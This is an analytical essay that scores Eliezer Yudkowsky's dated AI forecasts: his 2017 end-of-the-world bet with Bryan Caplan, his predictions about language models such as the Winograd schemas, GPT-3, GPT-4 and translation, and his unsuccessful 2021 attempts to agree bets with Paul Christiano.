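Someone who expects extinction can't gain from an ordinary bet on it, because nobody will be left to pay them if they are right. In the solution Caplan (2026) describes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the optimist pays in advance, so the pessimist can spend the money before the world ends. If the world survives, the pessimist returns the money with a profit for the optimist.

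This makes the bet a loan that the borrower need not repay if the world ends. In a comment on the 2017 announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since he would not have to repay his mortgage if the world ended either. He accepted that the bet made sense as a way for two well-known people to put their predictions on record.

Paying the pessimist first does not completely solve the problem. He gains only by spending the money before the world ends, so a careful borrower who sets aside $200 for repayment gains nothing from being right. The optimist is lending to someone who may expect never to have to repay him. One reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's reliability as a borrower depends on how firmly he believes in the danger. Another thought the biggest uncertainty was whether both sides would remember the bet and bother to settle it. These risks are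 tolerable for $200, but they would make it hard to arrange a bet large enough to prove conviction.

By Caplan's account, nobody else accepted his terms until 2026, when Greg Colburn took $250 in exchange for paying back $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. Caplan added that he had never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, which he thinks they would do if they took their own view seriously. But a person who gives extinction a 50% chance also has, by their own estimate, a 50% chance of living with the debt. Many people feared nuclear war without running up debts, and few would say their fear was insincere.

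### What probability the terms imply

Let *p* be the chance of doom by 2030 and *r* the yearly interest rate after inflation. The $100 could grow to 100 × (1 + *r*)¹³ dollars by the repayment date. Yudkowsky pays $200 only if the world survives, so his expected payment is 200 × (1 − *p*) dollars. The two amounts are equal when *p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³ / 2, and he expects to profit if he thinks doom is more likely than that.

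The table compares his break-even chance with Colburn's, assuming that Colburn has three and a half years to repay.

| Real interest rate | Yudkowsky, 13 years | Colburn, about 3½ years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 43% | 48% |
| 3% | 27% | 45% |
| 5% | 6% | 41% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 40% |

Colburn's bet is much more informative, because interest has little time to build up. Yudkowsky's break-even probability of doom depends almost entirely on how he could have invested the money. It is near 47% if he could have earned the roughly 0.5% a year that inflation-protected US government bonds paid in early 2017. American shares have returned more than 5.5% a year over the long run, and someone who expected that return on the $100 could take the bet even if they thought doom was impossible.

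Yudkowsky was also at least partly joking and wanted to lose, so he might have accepted the terms almost whatever probability he gave to doom by 2030.

The bet will also earn Caplan little credit if the world survives. Suppose Caplan assigns no probability to the world ending by 2030 and Yudkowsky assigns exactly the break-even probability. Caplan would then outscore Yudkowsky by one bit at an interest rate of zero, 0.45 bits at 3% and 0.09 bits at 5%.

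### The misreading of 2021

Cotra read far more into the bet in the 2021 transcript from Christiano and colleagues. She was pressing Yudkowsky to name something he would bet on against the superforecasters before 2030. She argued that because he had bet with Caplan, he must know enough to have strong views on timing. She then said that he disagreed with the superforecasters eventually, "e.g. >2/3 doom by 2030".

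Bensinger added a note to the transcript on 25 November saying that this was a misunderstanding and not a prediction of Yudkowsky's. Cotra confirmed on LessWrong that she had taken the figure from the bet and misread the odds as two to one. Yudkowsky already had Caplan's $100, so he stood to lose only $100 of his own, and the break-even chance was 50% before interest. It would have been two-thirds if he had been risking $200 to win $100.

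Yudkowsky made the same correction in his own comment. He had not objected during the talk because he thought she was guessing at his odds, not referring to the bet, and he saw no value in arguing over exact numbers. He called the error a "noteworthy example" of people's tendency to interpret him as more extreme than he is, and remarked that it had got past several readers he considered careful. This is one case of a number he never gave entering the record, which isn't enough to establish that such errors usually make him seem more extreme.

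### His other dated statements

Yudkowsky has given several other rough timelines for catastrophe, or for the AI he expects to cause it. In 2016 he declined to name a year and wrote that nobody else had good knowledge of the timing either. When pressed to infer a forecast from his own behavior, he said he seemed to be planning for 8 to 40 years.

| Statement | Has a date passed by December 2026? | Could it count against him? |
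|---|---|---|
| 2016: he seems to be planning for 8 to 40 years | 2024 has; 2056 has not | Barely |
| 2017: the Caplan bet | No; 1 January 2030 | Yes, but only slightly |
| 2021: his behavior implies a median for AGI "well before 2050" | No | Yes, if AGI has not arrived by 2050 |
| 2022: a child conceived now may have a fair chance of reaching kindergarten | No; 2028 or 2029 | No |
| 2023: six months is too short to close the gap in AI safety | Yes; September 2023 | It could have, but he was right |
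| 2023: making superhuman AI safe could take 30 years or more | No; 2053 | Yes, if someone succeeds much sooner |
| 2024: the time left looks more like 5 years than 50; it could be 2 or 10 | The 2 years have | Only gradually |
| Undated: play-money bets on extinction by 2030, at up to 40% | No | Yes, if they show his belief |

The 2016 range is weak as a prediction because Yudkowsky based both ends on his own planning. He thought he could do very little in under 8 years, and that he would have to plan again after 40 anyway. His December 2022 tweet about kindergarten sounds alarming but is almost impossible to refute. He wrote that parents conceiving that day "may have a fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten, so children born in 2023 starting school would be consistent with it.

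Yudkowsky's TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), contains the one deadline that has passed with a clear result. Responding to an open letter that called for a six-month pause, he wrote that "we are not going to bridge that gap in six months". Nobody did, though few people would have bet against him. The article's longer forecast is more useful. He argued that AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its current abilities, and that making superhuman AI safe "could very reasonably take at least half that long". If someone manages it by 2035, Yudkowsky will have been too pessimistic, and people will be alive to score the forecast.

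Yudkowsky made the February 2024 remark in an interview with the Guardian. Two years had passed by February 2026, but "could be two" is only an antiprediction. "More like five years than 50" is a little firmer. Sixteen years is about three times five and a third of 50, so the remark will start to look wrong if nothing has happened by around 2040. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares decline to give a date.

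The play-money bets are the closest thing to a stated probability. A LessWrong commenter reported that Yudkowsky had bet play money on Manifold that AI would wipe out humanity by 2030, at prices up to 40%. If 40% was his real estimate and humanity survives, his Brier score will be 0.16, worse than the score of anyone who gave extinction a lower probability. But the price may not have been his real estimate, because he could never have collected the winnings.

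### Betting on something earlier

The payout problem affects reputations as well as money. A reader of the 2021 transcript posed a hypothetical in which the world ends by 2030 in 55% of possible futures. Caplan would gain prestige in the other 45% and Yudkowsky would gain it in none, even if Yudkowsky had estimated the probability exactly.

The same problem distorts public markets on AI doom. Kendiukhov was warned in *AI doom markets* that prices in these markets work like opinion polls weighted by mana, since people who buy "yes" can't benefit from being right. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* adds that people who would buy "no" also have a reason to stay out, because they can earn more in other markets than by waiting years for a small profit.

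The usual reply is that pessimists can bet on earlier signs. Scrooge McDuck suggests forecasting smaller AI disasters. The worst plagues and wars are far larger than the moderate ones, but their sizes follow a regular pattern, so the number of moderate disasters gives some idea of how likely an enormous one is. This works only if large and small AI disasters follow the same pattern, and Yudkowsky seems to think they do not. A commenter on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, apparently Yudkowsky because the next person to reply addresses him, wrote that in most cases where AI kills that many people it kills everyone. The commenter called half a billion deaths that leave Manifold able to pay out "not very likely-seeming". A disaster of that size would therefore count against Yudkowsky as a forecaster, although most people would take it as a sign that he was right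 to worry.

Others have proposed betting on whether laws that would slow AI down will pass, such as a ban on new data centers. A pessimist who bets that such a law will pass and wins can expect to live long enough to enjoy the money. But the result would mostly measure skill at predicting politics, and whoever bets against the law gets a financial reason to oppose it.

Another Manifold market, *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, has no fixed date. Its test begins when advanced AI systems receive a larger share of the world's income than human workers do. If people are still alive in the two years after that, traders must judge whether Yudkowsky will admit that he was wrong, and at one point they put the chance at 46%. People would survive to see the result, but it depends on what he admits, and he could reply that the AI running the economy was not yet smarter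 than humans. If he ever said he was more than 50% sure that AI would kill everyone within a year, a claim Kendiukhov set up markets about, that would be a cleaner test because everybody would know the answer twelve months later.

In the 2021 talks, Yudkowsky accepted that "at the very end, bets can no longer settle". Cotra and Christiano wanted him to name disagreements that would show up sooner. Christiano disliked the idea of a bet on world economic growth because he could not win it until the end. Yudkowsky was willing to bet if Christiano made a claim narrow enough for them to disagree on, but he doubted that he could supply many such forecasts himself, saying "I don't think I know a lot about the before-end-of-days."

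## Forecasts about language models, 2017 to 2023

In October 2017, Yudkowsky argued in his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that nobody can forecast AI far ahead. He described a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. A fire alarm helps because everybody hears it at once and nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky predicted that nothing short of a working AGI would serve as an alarm for AI, and that people would keep arguing about the signs until very near the end.

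In the same essay he recalled someone else's forecast about how well computers would understand English. Over the next six years he made several remarks of his own about language models, the programs that learn to predict the next word of a text and now run chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### The panel and the Winograd schemas

At a conference about a year before the essay, most of a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them from the audience to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, which is hard to score because nobody specified the number of dishes or the kitchen. The other named Winograd schemas. Recent programs had scored 50 or 60% on them, and the panelist felt "quite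 confident" that no technique would reach "80, 90%" in the next two years.

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In the standard example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large or too small. "It" refers to the trophy if the word is "large" and the suitcase if the word is "small". A program sees one sentence of the pair, chosen at random, and has to say what the pronoun refers to. Guessing scores 50%, and people score close to 100%.

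The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the test in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains how he tried to exclude sentences with easy clues. A sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant would not qualify, since pills cannot be pregnant. Nor would a sentence about a fast racecar and a slow school bus, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. The remaining sentences seemed to require common sense, such as knowing how objects fit inside one another.

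Yudkowsky wrote in the essay that an unexpected breakthrough had come a few months after the panel. The breakthrough had not reached 80%, but he suspected that the panelist was "feeling slightly more nervous now", with a year left. He could not find the paper he remembered, so he linked to another with scores of up to 70%. That 70% was probably on a different set of questions. According to *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019), the best known solutions to the standard 273 questions were from 2018 and scored 63.7%.

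| Date | Score | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Little better than chance | Public contest |
| 2018 | 63.7% | Standard set |
| Late 2018 or early 2019 | The panelist's two years end | |
| Early 2019 | 71% | Standard set |
| May 2019 | 72.5% | Standard set |
| June 2019 | 89.0% | A related set |
| November 2019 | 90.1% | Standard set |

The panelist was therefore right. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in late 2021, adding that it was "very barely so" because models beat the schemas the year after. Models did reach 80% within months of the deadline, but when the two years ran out, the best score on the standard set was still about 16 points short, so the outcome would not have looked close at the time.

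Yudkowsky gave no probability in his remark about nerves. If he would have said 70% and the panelist was 90% sure, the panelist scored better by about a third of a bit.

By 2021 Yudkowsky had concluded from the episode that, except in very obvious cases, no one can reliably rule something out more than about two years ahead. The Winograd forecast fits this rule well, but it is only one case, and the panel's only other answer is too vague to count as a second.

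### How the schemas fell

Some people had predicted more than the panelist did. Kocijan and colleagues quote a February 2011 email in which Douglas Hofstadter, who writes on minds and machines, warned that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" but no understanding. Two months later the language researcher Ed Hovy remarked that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he led the work that reached 72.5%.

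The methods were indeed simple. A language model can replace "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and pick the sentence to which it assigns the higher probability. *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations* (2020) attributes the 71% that OpenAI's GPT-2 scored in 2019 to this method. Training models on thousands of similar sentences raised scores further.

Keisuke Sakaguchi's team at the Allen Institute for AI reached 90.1% in this way, but doubted that the score meant much. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a schema about a tree that crashed through a roof, in which the owner must get "it" either removed or repaired, depending on the version. A model can work out what "it" refers to just by knowing that people talk about removing trees and repairing roofs. Earlier researchers had found word associations like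 this in 13.5% of the standard questions.

The team collected about 44,000 new problems and used a program to remove those a simple classifier could answer from statistical patterns. On the filtered test, their best model scored 79.1%, compared with 94% for people. OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023. Researchers have kept producing harder variants, and *WinoWhat* (2025) describes several.

This doesn't affect the panelist's forecast, which was about the score "regardless of the techniques people use". But it supports a general claim in Yudkowsky's essay that the first impressive-looking tasks AI solves will be those whose difficulty people have most overestimated. The Winograd schemas, which AI solved two years after he wrote this, are a good example.

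### Has an alarm sounded?

The essay's main prediction has held so far, since researchers still disagree about how close AGI is and how dangerous it would be. It is also hard to refute, because Yudkowsky allowed that it might become acceptable to say AGI was ten or fifteen years off, and that the signs might become blatant. The prediction fails only if nearly everyone agrees that AGI is close before anyone has built it.

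The details are easier to check, and they seem to have held up less well. Yudkowsky imagined that heads of major AI groups would be publishing articles against worrying about the destruction of all life right up to the end. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Yudkowsky was partly right, because Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, continued to dismiss the danger.

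Yudkowsky also imagined skeptics in the last years or months before the end pointing out that no AI was writing computer science papers or "holding a truly sensible conversation with a human". GPT-4 could hold such a conversation by the spring of 2023, and the end has not come in the three and a half years since. He called his scenario implausibly specific and said he made it up to be concrete, so these details deserve little weight. But they place fluent conversation very late in the order of events, and he later admitted getting that order wrong.

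### Scaling before and after GPT-3

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion and nearly the same design. It could write passable essays, answer questions and learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions. OpenAI achieved this mainly by scaling, which people in these arguments call "stacking more layers".

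In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo's method would obviously not scale to AGI, and that it was hard to guess how many further insights AGI would need. These remarks show that he thought reaching AGI would take a series of discoveries, but they are not about language models and don't set a limit on what a bigger network could do.

In 2021, Yudkowsky claimed to have done better than Hanson and named others who had also made correct bold predictions about AI. One was Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. Yudkowsky credited Amodei with foreseeing that stacking layers would produce GPT-2 and GPT-3 "instead of just asymptoting and petering out", but didn't claim to have foreseen this himself. He had probably expected less than Amodei, but scoring his view would require a statement he made before 2019.

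After GPT-3, he remained unconvinced that scale was enough. He told Christiano and Cotra in 2021 that he had specific ideas about how to reach AGI that went beyond scaling. Elsewhere that year he wrote that going beyond GPT-3 in some respects might require changes to the network's architecture (how its parts connect). He has not published the ideas, and almost any result would be consistent with his claim that changes "may be needed".

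Christiano's opposing view was more specific. In November 2021 Yudkowsky asked him what more layers would achieve within five years. Christiano answered that bigger models, known training methods and simple ways of using extra computation when answering would make AI steadily better at proving theorems, learning new skills and automating research. He thought none of these abilities would reach human level in that time, and that "we'll have crappy versions of all of them".

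Those five years ended in November 2026. By then, AI systems had proved conjectures that had resisted mathematicians for decades, so theorem proving was far beyond "crappy". Christiano named the right ingredients but set the level too low. The result counts against him, but it doesn't count in favor of Yudkowsky, who offered no competing forecast of what scaling would do.

### The uses of GPT-3

In September 2021, Yudkowsky said that GPT-3 had "very few applications" because it was "not quite right and not quite complete". He compared it to a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations, which he called "economically almost worthless". Christiano thought GPT-3 was held back far more by being "really dumb" than by failing to cover every case.

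The remark was debatable as a description of 2021. OpenAI had counted more than 300 applications using GPT-3 that March, and GitHub was testing a programming assistant built on Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 that bears on Yudkowsky's 2016 forecast about machine programming, but the sums of money involved were small.

Yudkowsky's explanation held up less well than his description. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on a further-trained descendant of GPT-3, and within weeks it had tens of millions of users. It still made things up and failed at simple arithmetic. But someone who asks for a draft letter can fix its mistakes, whereas a driver cannot undo a crash, so a model that is right most of the time can be very useful. Christiano's explanation fits better because use grew as the models became more capable, long before they became reliable.

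### GPT-4 and the 2023 concession

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. About two weeks later, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*, Yudkowsky said that GPT-4 had gone further than he had expected stacking layers to go. He acknowledged that OpenAI might have done more than stack layers, since the company had not published the design.

Later in the interview he said he had expected a series of separate discoveries, like the invention of the transformer, the type of network behind all the GPT models. A final discovery would then produce something more clearly general. He thought OpenAI had probably taken the design of GPT-3, put twenty times as much computation into it, and got something that was "maybe just barely a general intelligence", which was "not quite how I expected it to play out".

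Outside estimates of the increase in computation are higher, at around seventyfold. If they are right, scale contributed even more to GPT-4 than Yudkowsky supposed.

This is the clearest miss in his record on language models, and the evidence for it is his own admission. Its size is unknown because he had never written down how far he thought scaling would go. He still deserves some credit for telling a very large audience within weeks that a new model had contradicted his view of what the technology could do.

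He also tried to correct for the error, telling Fridman that he was "trying not to be wrong in the same way that I've been wrong before". He said that GPT-5 might be more unambiguously a general intelligence, and that he was no longer willing to say that GPT-6 would not end the world. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and people still disagreed about whether it was general. GPT-6 has since come out too, and the world has not ended. Neither result counts as a miss, because neither remark predicted an outcome.

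In another interview that spring, Yudkowsky said he had found it easier to picture AI with every ability than AI with some abilities and not others. He had therefore paid too little attention to the stage in between, and GPT-4 was "hanging out for longer in a weird, near-human space" than he had pictured. He had run into the same problem in 2016, when he thought AlphaGo had passed quickly through the human range and Lee then won a game against it. More than three years after the interview, language models are still uneven. They surpass specialists at some tasks and still make mistakes a child would not.

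### Reasoning training: more layers or a new idea?

Since 2024 much of the progress has come from a method that neither man described in detail in 2021. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many approaches and training strengthens those that earn a reward. If this method was the missing insight, Yudkowsky's doubts about scaling look more justified.

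In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a test in which its researchers trained an existing language model on mathematics and programming problems, rewarding it mainly for correct final answers. They added no layers, and the model's score on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%.

Increasing model size alone had helped less. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it was released in February 2025, had no training of this kind and scored 36.7% on the same contest. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model built to be small and cheap, scored 87.3%.

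So reasoning training involves more than adding layers. But the network keeps its design, reinforcement learning is decades old, and the gains grow with the computation spent on training and on thinking time. Using written-out thoughts was not new either, since MIRI's own Visible Thoughts Project began collecting examples in 2021. Christiano's phrases "known training methods" and "simple ways of using extra computation" cover most of what happened, but they are vague enough to cover much else.

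Yudkowsky seems to deserve partial credit for expecting further discoveries, but none so far for expecting a new architecture. The leading companies do not publish the designs of their strongest models, so those designs could include an important change that is not publicly known. Even if they do, his 2023 concession would still hold, because GPT-4 surprised him before anyone had released a model trained to reason this way.

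### The translation forecast

In November 2021 Yudkowsky offered Christiano what he called "a rare tendril of guessing". He argued that GPT-3 wrote so well that it must contain enough understanding to translate between Chinese and English, sounding like a native speaker and staying basically faithful to the original. He said nobody yet knew how to train a network to bring this ability out, but a network of GPT-3's size should be able to learn it.

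He drew out three consequences himself:

- About 170 billion weights would probably be enough for the first such translator, without going to 1.7 trillion.
- The translator might need no important change of architecture.
- People would see in retrospect that the computing power of 2020 had been sufficient.

He gave no date. He said the ability might arrive without a sudden jump, and that people might take twenty years to find the trick.

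Later evidence supports the claim about size. In September 2025 Tencent released a translation model that was a transformer, like GPT-3, but had only 7 billion weights, about a twenty-fifth as many. Tencent reported that its models had come first in 30 of 31 language pairs, including English to Chinese, at that year's main machine-translation contest.

The claim about computing power is plausible too. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or word fragment). At that rate, the computation OpenAI used for GPT-3 would train a 7-billion-weight network on about 7.5 trillion tokens, 25 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. That is plenty for a strong small model, though Tencent may have used more computation.

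"Sounding like a native speaker" is harder to settle. Tencent's ranking came from automatic scoring, and first place in a contest only means beating the other entrants. The organizers of the 2024 contest had concluded that translation was still unsolved. Most readers would accept the better systems' translations of ordinary news or business text as fluent and faithful, but would find more faults in their translations of literature or slang.

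It is also unclear whether the first excellent translator had 170 billion weights or fewer. Many people would say it was GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has kept secret and which outsiders believe to be much larger. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that a network of GPT-3's size is big enough to translate excellently.

Even if the forecast clearly came true, Yudkowsky would deserve little credit over Christiano, who replied that he would not be surprised if a model that size translated relatively well. Microsoft researchers had announced in 2018 that their system matched human translators on Chinese news sentences. Researchers in Zurich and Edinburgh soon showed that professional translators still preferred the human versions when they read whole articles, so further improvement was possible but would not have been very surprising. The forecast was also nearly impossible to prove wrong,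 because if no good translator had appeared by now, Yudkowsky could have said that nobody had found the right way to train one.

### Gato and the Metaculus date

In May 2022 DeepMind introduced Gato, a single network with about 1.2 billion weights that could play video games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It did few of these things very well. Metaculus's forecast date for an early form of general AI moved sharply earlier, and Yudkowsky mocked the forecasters for needing the news. Jotto999 preserves the tweet, which begins "What strange inputs other people require instead of the empty string". An empty string is text with no characters, so he meant that they could have reached the same conclusion without any news. He added that he himself "didn't update off this."

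The mockery rests on the sound rule that someone who can tell which way their estimate will move next should move it now. In another tweet, Yudkowsky complained that others were updating in "excruciatingly predictable directions", when a sane person's estimates should wander at random.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, agreed with him about Gato in the comments on Jotto999's post. Kokotajlo argued that DeepMind had only combined components published over the previous few years, so the Metaculus forecast should have changed earlier. But David Johnston, one of the forecasters on the question, explained there why he had changed his forecast after Gato. The question required a single system to pass several tests involving both language and a video game, including scoring 90% on a hard version of the Winograd challenge. Johnston had doubted that anyone would bother to combine such different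 abilities in one system. When Gato showed that somebody would, he changed his date from 2034 to 2026. That was a sensible response to the wording of the question, regardless of what Gato revealed about AI in general.

A good forecast can also move sharply toward an earlier date. Suppose each year has a 10% chance of a breakthrough that makes the expected date nine years earlier, and that in the other 90% of years the date moves one year later. The average movement is zero, as the rule requires, but every large move is toward an earlier date. Two large moves in April and May 2022 are more suspicious than one, and they give Yudkowsky's complaint some support.

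The later movement of the dates supports him only in the long run. On the site's stricter question about general AI, the median moved seven years later between July and September 2022, then moved partly back. Anyone who had concluded from Gato that the date always moves earlier would have been wrong that summer. On the easier question, the median had fallen to the second half of the 2020s by the time GPT-4 came out, and it stayed there through 2025.

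To show that he had been ahead of Metaculus, Yudkowsky would need to have given an earlier date. He wrote that he had jumped ahead of other people "6 years earlier", which points to 2016, when his planning range was 2024 to 2056. Johnston recalled that his own date was 2034 when the Metaculus community's was 2042. Yudkowsky thought the community's date was very slow, but it falls near the middle of his 2016 range.

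## The 2021 search for bets with Paul Christiano

Yudkowsky never gave the Metaculus forecasters a date to compare with theirs. Paul Christiano tried harder than anyone else to get him to make a prediction that could be compared with other people's. Christiano had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, and in 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in Berkeley. He too thinks AI may kill everyone, but he expects it to transform the economy first. The two argued in writing in September and November 2021. Cotra and several others joined in, and MIRI published the transcripts.

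Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about takeoff, the transition from AI with roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. In a 2018 essay, Christiano had predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual 3 or 4%, so people would see AI changing everything well before it could take over. Yudkowsky expected AI to have little economic effect until everyone suddenly died. In the first transcript of their discussion, he describes his most likely future as one where "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

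Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one and make money from it, and that investors will then crowd in and use up the easy gains. Yudkowsky replied that a slightly worse prototype may be useless. He gave the example of the Wright brothers, whose prototypes before the Flyer were not working aircraft that flew 80% slower. He also thought regulators would keep merely clever AI out of housing and medicine, so only an AI able to get around governments would have a large effect.

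### Why they could not agree on terms

Christiano told Yudkowsky to choose any topic and offered to make a prediction that Yudkowsky could bet against. He did so partly because he was annoyed by Yudkowsky's claim that people who accepted arguments like Christiano's had been "caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Christiano thought anyone who made this claim should be able to name something that would surprise those people next.

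Yudkowsky answered that on most questions about the next few years he would repeat what superforecasters say, which is usually that the trend will continue. He expected to disagree with them only late in the process. Christiano and colleagues record that he thought some trends would break upward before then but couldn't say which. He also decided not to work on learning to beat superforecasters in particular fields, even though it might bring him prestige.

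Christiano, on the other hand, expected to beat superforecasters on most questions about machine learning. That should have made a bet easy, because Yudkowsky could have looked up the superforecasters' forecast and taken it against Christiano's. In the next transcript, by the two of them and Cotra, Yudkowsky would not promise to do this, because he remembered superforecasters getting AlphaGo wrong and knew that Christiano had some expertise. Carl Shulman, a researcher who had joined the discussion, pointed Yudkowsky and Christiano to a Metaculus tournament on AI with forecasts they could bet against, but they went back to discussing their theories.

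| Proposal | Why it did not become a bet |
|---|---|
| Scores on MATH, a set of school-contest problems | Yudkowsky was reluctant to bet against an established trend |
| A basket of trends, several of which would break upward | Nobody listed the trends or defined a break |
| Yearly income from AI coding tools | Yudkowsky would not be surprised by either stagnation or a leap, and feared that competition would hold income down |
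| Ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year | Both doubted it, and Christiano's view set no date for it |
| $10 trillion spent on training one model | Christiano did not expect it until after the danger from AI had arrived |
| Very fast economic growth before the end | Yudkowsky could win only as the world was ending |
| A machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis before growth reaches 7% a year | Christiano decided that a proof would not surprise him much |
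| A clever idea worth more than four times the computing power | They never fixed the field, the date or the way to measure it |
| A strict Turing test | They both expected AI to fail it until very late |

The items about salaries and the $10 trillion model come partly from a list Yudkowsky gave in the comments under Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). That post describes the one bet they made, on an AI winning gold at the mathematical olympiad. Yudkowsky offered both items as events that would fit Christiano's view of the future better than his own. Neither event has happened, but Christiano had not predicted that they would happen by now.

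In the same comments, Christiano offered terms for a bet on economic growth. Yudkowsky would win once the end looked too close to leave time for four years of fast growth, for example if the economy grew 50% in one year after growing less than 10% the year before. World growth has stayed near 3% a year, so neither man would have won yet.

### How some of the unmade bets would have turned out

Yudkowsky would probably have won a bet that scores on the MATH benchmark would rise faster than the existing trend. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH in March 2021, the best model solved 6.9% of the problems. They estimated that if scores kept rising with model size at the same rate, a model would need about 10³⁵ weights to reach 40%. In June 2022, Google's Minerva reached 50% with 540 billion (5.4 × 10¹¹) weights. Professional forecasters hired by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt had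 given a median forecast of 12.7% for that month.

Cotra had suggested almost exactly this bet and was surprised when Yudkowsky didn't take it. Christiano might not have lost much on it, because he planned to allow for scores on hard problems staying flat for a while and then climbing. But a bet against the size trend itself, which Cotra also suggested, would have clearly won within nine months.

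Yudkowsky would also have done well betting on coding tools. Christiano guessed that income from Codex, OpenAI's programming model, would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he might be talked into taking "literally anything else but that". Four doublings from $10 million would give $160 million a year, but in December 2025 Anthropic announced that its coding tool, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its general release. Christiano had wanted a bet with a single threshold, and his guess would have been far too low for that kind of bet too.

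The most useful numbers in the transcripts are about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a machine would prove it before the world economy grew by 7% a year for a sustained period. Yudkowsky answered a different question, putting the chance of a machine proof before the end of the world at "maybe 65%" if the end was fairly far off and 40% if it was within about five years. AI proved the hypothesis in November 2026, just over five years after these forecasts, when growth was nowhere near 7%.

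If the 65% can stand in for an answer to Christiano's question, Yudkowsky is almost a full bit ahead. If the 40% is used instead, he leads by about a quarter of a bit. He deserves some credit for choosing the example, since he argued that a proof could easily come long before AI transformed the economy. But two days later Christiano said that a proof was "not that surprising" (Christiano and colleagues). Yudkowsky had also worried that the problem might suit existing methods, and he did not press for the bet.

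Spending on AI is slight evidence for Christiano's view. Christiano and colleagues record Yudkowsky saying that observers should start to lean toward Christiano's view once particular AGI projects passed $50 billion. He thought that $10 trillion would favor Christiano by perhaps twenty to one. A day later, he described the $50 billion as the amount invested in one model. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a data-center project with a planned cost of $500 billion, but nobody has reported spending $50 billion on training a single model.

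The dispute over how much new ideas matter is harder to settle. Christiano said that within a few years he would be very surprised if a new idea helped more than four times the computing power would. Yudkowsky expected further gains as large as the one from the transformer. Christiano thought the transformer had matched older translation systems with a tenth to a hundredth of the computation. Training models to reason, which let OpenAI's small o3-mini beat its much larger GPT-4.5 at contest mathematics, looks like a gain of that size. But Christiano mainly doubted that a small team could get far ahead in a crowded field, and OpenAI was one of the largest laboratories in it.

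Yudkowsky thought AI would not pass a full Turing test before the world was ending, and Christiano thought it would not pass before the first four-year doubling of the economy. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that GPT-4.5 had passed an easier version. Judges chatted with it and a person for five minutes, and picked it as the human 73% of the time. Both forecasts may have been wrong, but this result does not refute either, because Christiano wanted judges who were unusually good at spotting machines and had several rounds to learn from their mistakes.

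### The shrinking interval

When Christiano pressed Yudkowsky for any prediction, he offered one he called weak and general. He said the time between AI first managing a narrow task and AI far surpassing the best humans at it would keep shrinking, as he thought it had between chess and Go. This is a real forecast, because the intervals could have stayed the same or lengthened.

The table tests it with two starting points, since Yudkowsky didn't say how well a program must do a task before the clock starts.

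| Task | Beginner or average level | Strong level | Past the best humans | Years from each start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1967: plays in human tournaments | 1983: earns a master's rating | 1997: beats the world champion | 30 and 14 |
| Go | 1968: beats beginners | 2012: strong amateur | 2016: beats Lee Sedol | 48 and 4 |
| MATH | March 2021: 6.9% | June 2022: 50% | September 2024: about 95% | 3½ and 2 |
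| Contest programming | February 2022: middle of the field | September 2024: top 11% | September 2025: outscores every team at the university world finals | 3½ and 1 |
| Research mathematics | December 2023: improves a known result | Late 2025: solves minor open problems | November 2026: proves the Riemann hypothesis | 3 and 1 |

Measured from a strong level, the intervals shrink from fourteen years to about one year. Measured from the beginner level, Go took eighteen years longer than chess, which contradicts Yudkowsky's initial example, although every later task was much faster than either. MATH is an awkward case because scores can't exceed 100%. The human used for comparison is a three-time olympiad gold medalist, who scored 90%.

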